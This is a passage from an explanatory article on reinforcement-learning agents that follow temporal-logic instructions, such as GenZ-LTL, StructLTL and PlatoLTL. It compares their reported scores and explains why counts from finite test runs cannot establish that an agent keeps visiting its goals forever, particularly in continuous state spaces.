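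5. When the automaton moves to a new state, the agent picks the next sub-goal. If the current one takes too long, the agent tries another.

Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL on a 7 × 7 grid with randomly placed letters and on a simulated robot that moves among coloured zones. One instruction, a patrol like the one on the ring, is to visit blue, yellow and green infinitely often and never enter magenta. In runs of 10,000 steps, GenZ-LTL averaged 32.75 rounds and entered magenta in 3 per cent of runs. An earlier agent, DeepLTL, averaged 15.73 rounds and entered magenta in 38 per cent.

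An agent that takes one sub-goal at a time can reach it and still be unable to reach the next, as in the chain of proofs with two lanes. Abate and colleagues give an example in which a robot must fetch a parcel and then a tool. Two one-way conveyor belts lead to rooms with parcels, but only one room has the right tool. An agent whose input describes only the parcel picks the right room half the time. SemLTL avoids this problem because its input also describes what the instruction will require later.

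In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) gave their agent, StructLTL, the whole sequence of upcoming sub-goals. They tested it among coloured zones where entering a purple zone makes all green zones disappear. On three finite tasks that require planning around this, StructLTL succeeded in 92 to 94 per cent of runs and GenZ-LTL in 49 to 65 per cent. Looking ahead made less difference on three endless tasks, where StructLTL averaged 3.1 to 4.6 accepting cycles in 1,000 steps and GenZ-LTL averaged 2.8 to 4.4.

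*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) extends StructLTL to instructions that contain numbers, such as a position in space. A small neural network turns each position, colour or orientation into part of the policy's description of its goal, so the agent can handle values it hasn't met in training. PlatoLTL also gives the agent extra reward for getting closer to its current sub-goal. This reward is the discounted change in a bounded score, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. It matters most for a robot arm that has to pick up and move cubes, where it raised the success rate on finite tasks from almost zero to between 76 and 97 per cent.

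One of the arm's endless tasks is to carry a cube back and forth between two positions forever without taking it to either of two others. Across its six endless tasks, the arm's average ranged from 4.9 to 39.4 accepting visits in 2,000 steps. The average for two drones under a single policy ranged from 4.5 to 8.0.

### What the scores count

All these scores come from finite runs, and they do not all count the same thing.

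| Agent | Steps in a test run | What the score counts | Some average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 750 on the grid, 10,000 among the zones | accepting visits, in runs that never enter a forbidden place | 55 to 209 on the grid, 33 and 55 among the zones |
| StructLTL | 1,000 | completed accepting cycles | 3.1 to 4.6 on three zone tasks |
| PlatoLTL | 2,000 | accepting visits of the automaton | 14 and 30 for a walking robot, 4.5 to 8.0 for two drones |

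The table leaves out instructions to stay somewhere from some point on, which produce much larger numbers. For these, Guo and colleagues count the consecutive steps the agent has spent in the right place when the run ends, and GenZ-LTL averaged 8,136. Cloete and colleagues count an accepting visit at every step after the agent has guessed that it will stay, so their walking robot scored over 800 on these tasks.

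The count also depends on the choice of automaton. If the automaton advances on A, then B, then C, a robot going anticlockwise round the ring completes a round every 12 steps. If it advances on A, then C, then B, the same robot completes a round every 6 steps and gets twice the score, even though both automata accept the same runs. In four of PlatoLTL's tasks, the automaton counts one visit at its first step whatever the robot does, so a score of 1.0 means the robot has achieved nothing. The extra visit doesn't affect recurrence, but it matters when the average is 4.7.

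No score from finite runs can establish recurrence, and an average may not even show whether the agents were still visiting their sub-goals when the test ended. An agent that completes a round every 300 steps makes 33 rounds in 10,000 steps, and so does one that completes a round every 150 steps but gets permanently stuck halfway through. Reporting the longest gap between visits in each run and the time of the last visit would be more informative.

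The scores are still evidence about rates. GenZ-LTL's runs on the three-colour patrol add up to about 16,000 rounds. Even if the agent never got stuck in those rounds, its chance of getting stuck for good could still be about 0.00019 per round. At that rate, it would have only about a 15 per cent chance of completing 10,000 rounds. The 3 per cent of runs that entered magenta are a more obvious problem. If every 10,000 steps carried an independent 3 per cent risk, the agent would avoid magenta for a million steps with a probability of about 5 per cent, and forever with probability 0.

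On the grid, a finite test could sometimes show whether the agent visits its sub-goals infinitely often. The grid has 49 cells, so a four-state automaton gives 196 pairs of cell and automaton state. If the layout is fixed, moves aren't random and the agent always makes the same choice in the same pair, then its run is a lasso, which repeats a pair within 196 steps and follows the same loop from then on. The tester only has to check whether that loop contains an accepting visit. For GenZ-LTL, two steps would match only if the agent's timer and the sub-goals it has already given up on were also the same. A count of visits over 750 steps doesn't use any of this information.

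### Continuous states

The zones, the drones and the robot arm all have continuous states, so a run may never repeat a state exactly. The arguments about rewards and samples also rely on finitely many states and can fail otherwise.

Suppose a robot starts by choosing a speed greater than 0 and at most 1, and its risk of burning out in each round is 0.001 times that speed. At any speed, it almost surely burns out eventually. But for any fixed λ, a slow enough robot completes so many rounds before burning out that its expected reward is close to 1, which is more than the expected reward of the robot that has a 0.9 probability of patrolling forever. So this system has no critical λ, although every finite system has one. The burnout probabilities also have no positive lower bound, so the guarantee that requires one doesn't apply.

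An agent also cannot try every action in infinitely many states. To draw conclusions about states it hasn't visited, it needs a limit on how much behaviour can differ between nearby states, like the one used to extend neural closure certificates from samples to whole regions. Such a limit is hard to justify for recurrence, because two almost identical starting points can lead to different outcomes, such as just clearing an obstacle or getting caught on it. The agents also store their policies and estimates in neural networks, and training may settle on a policy that isn't the best even for the given reward. A certificate for the finished controller avoids these questions about learning, but it requires a model of the environment and a ranking function that fits the controller.
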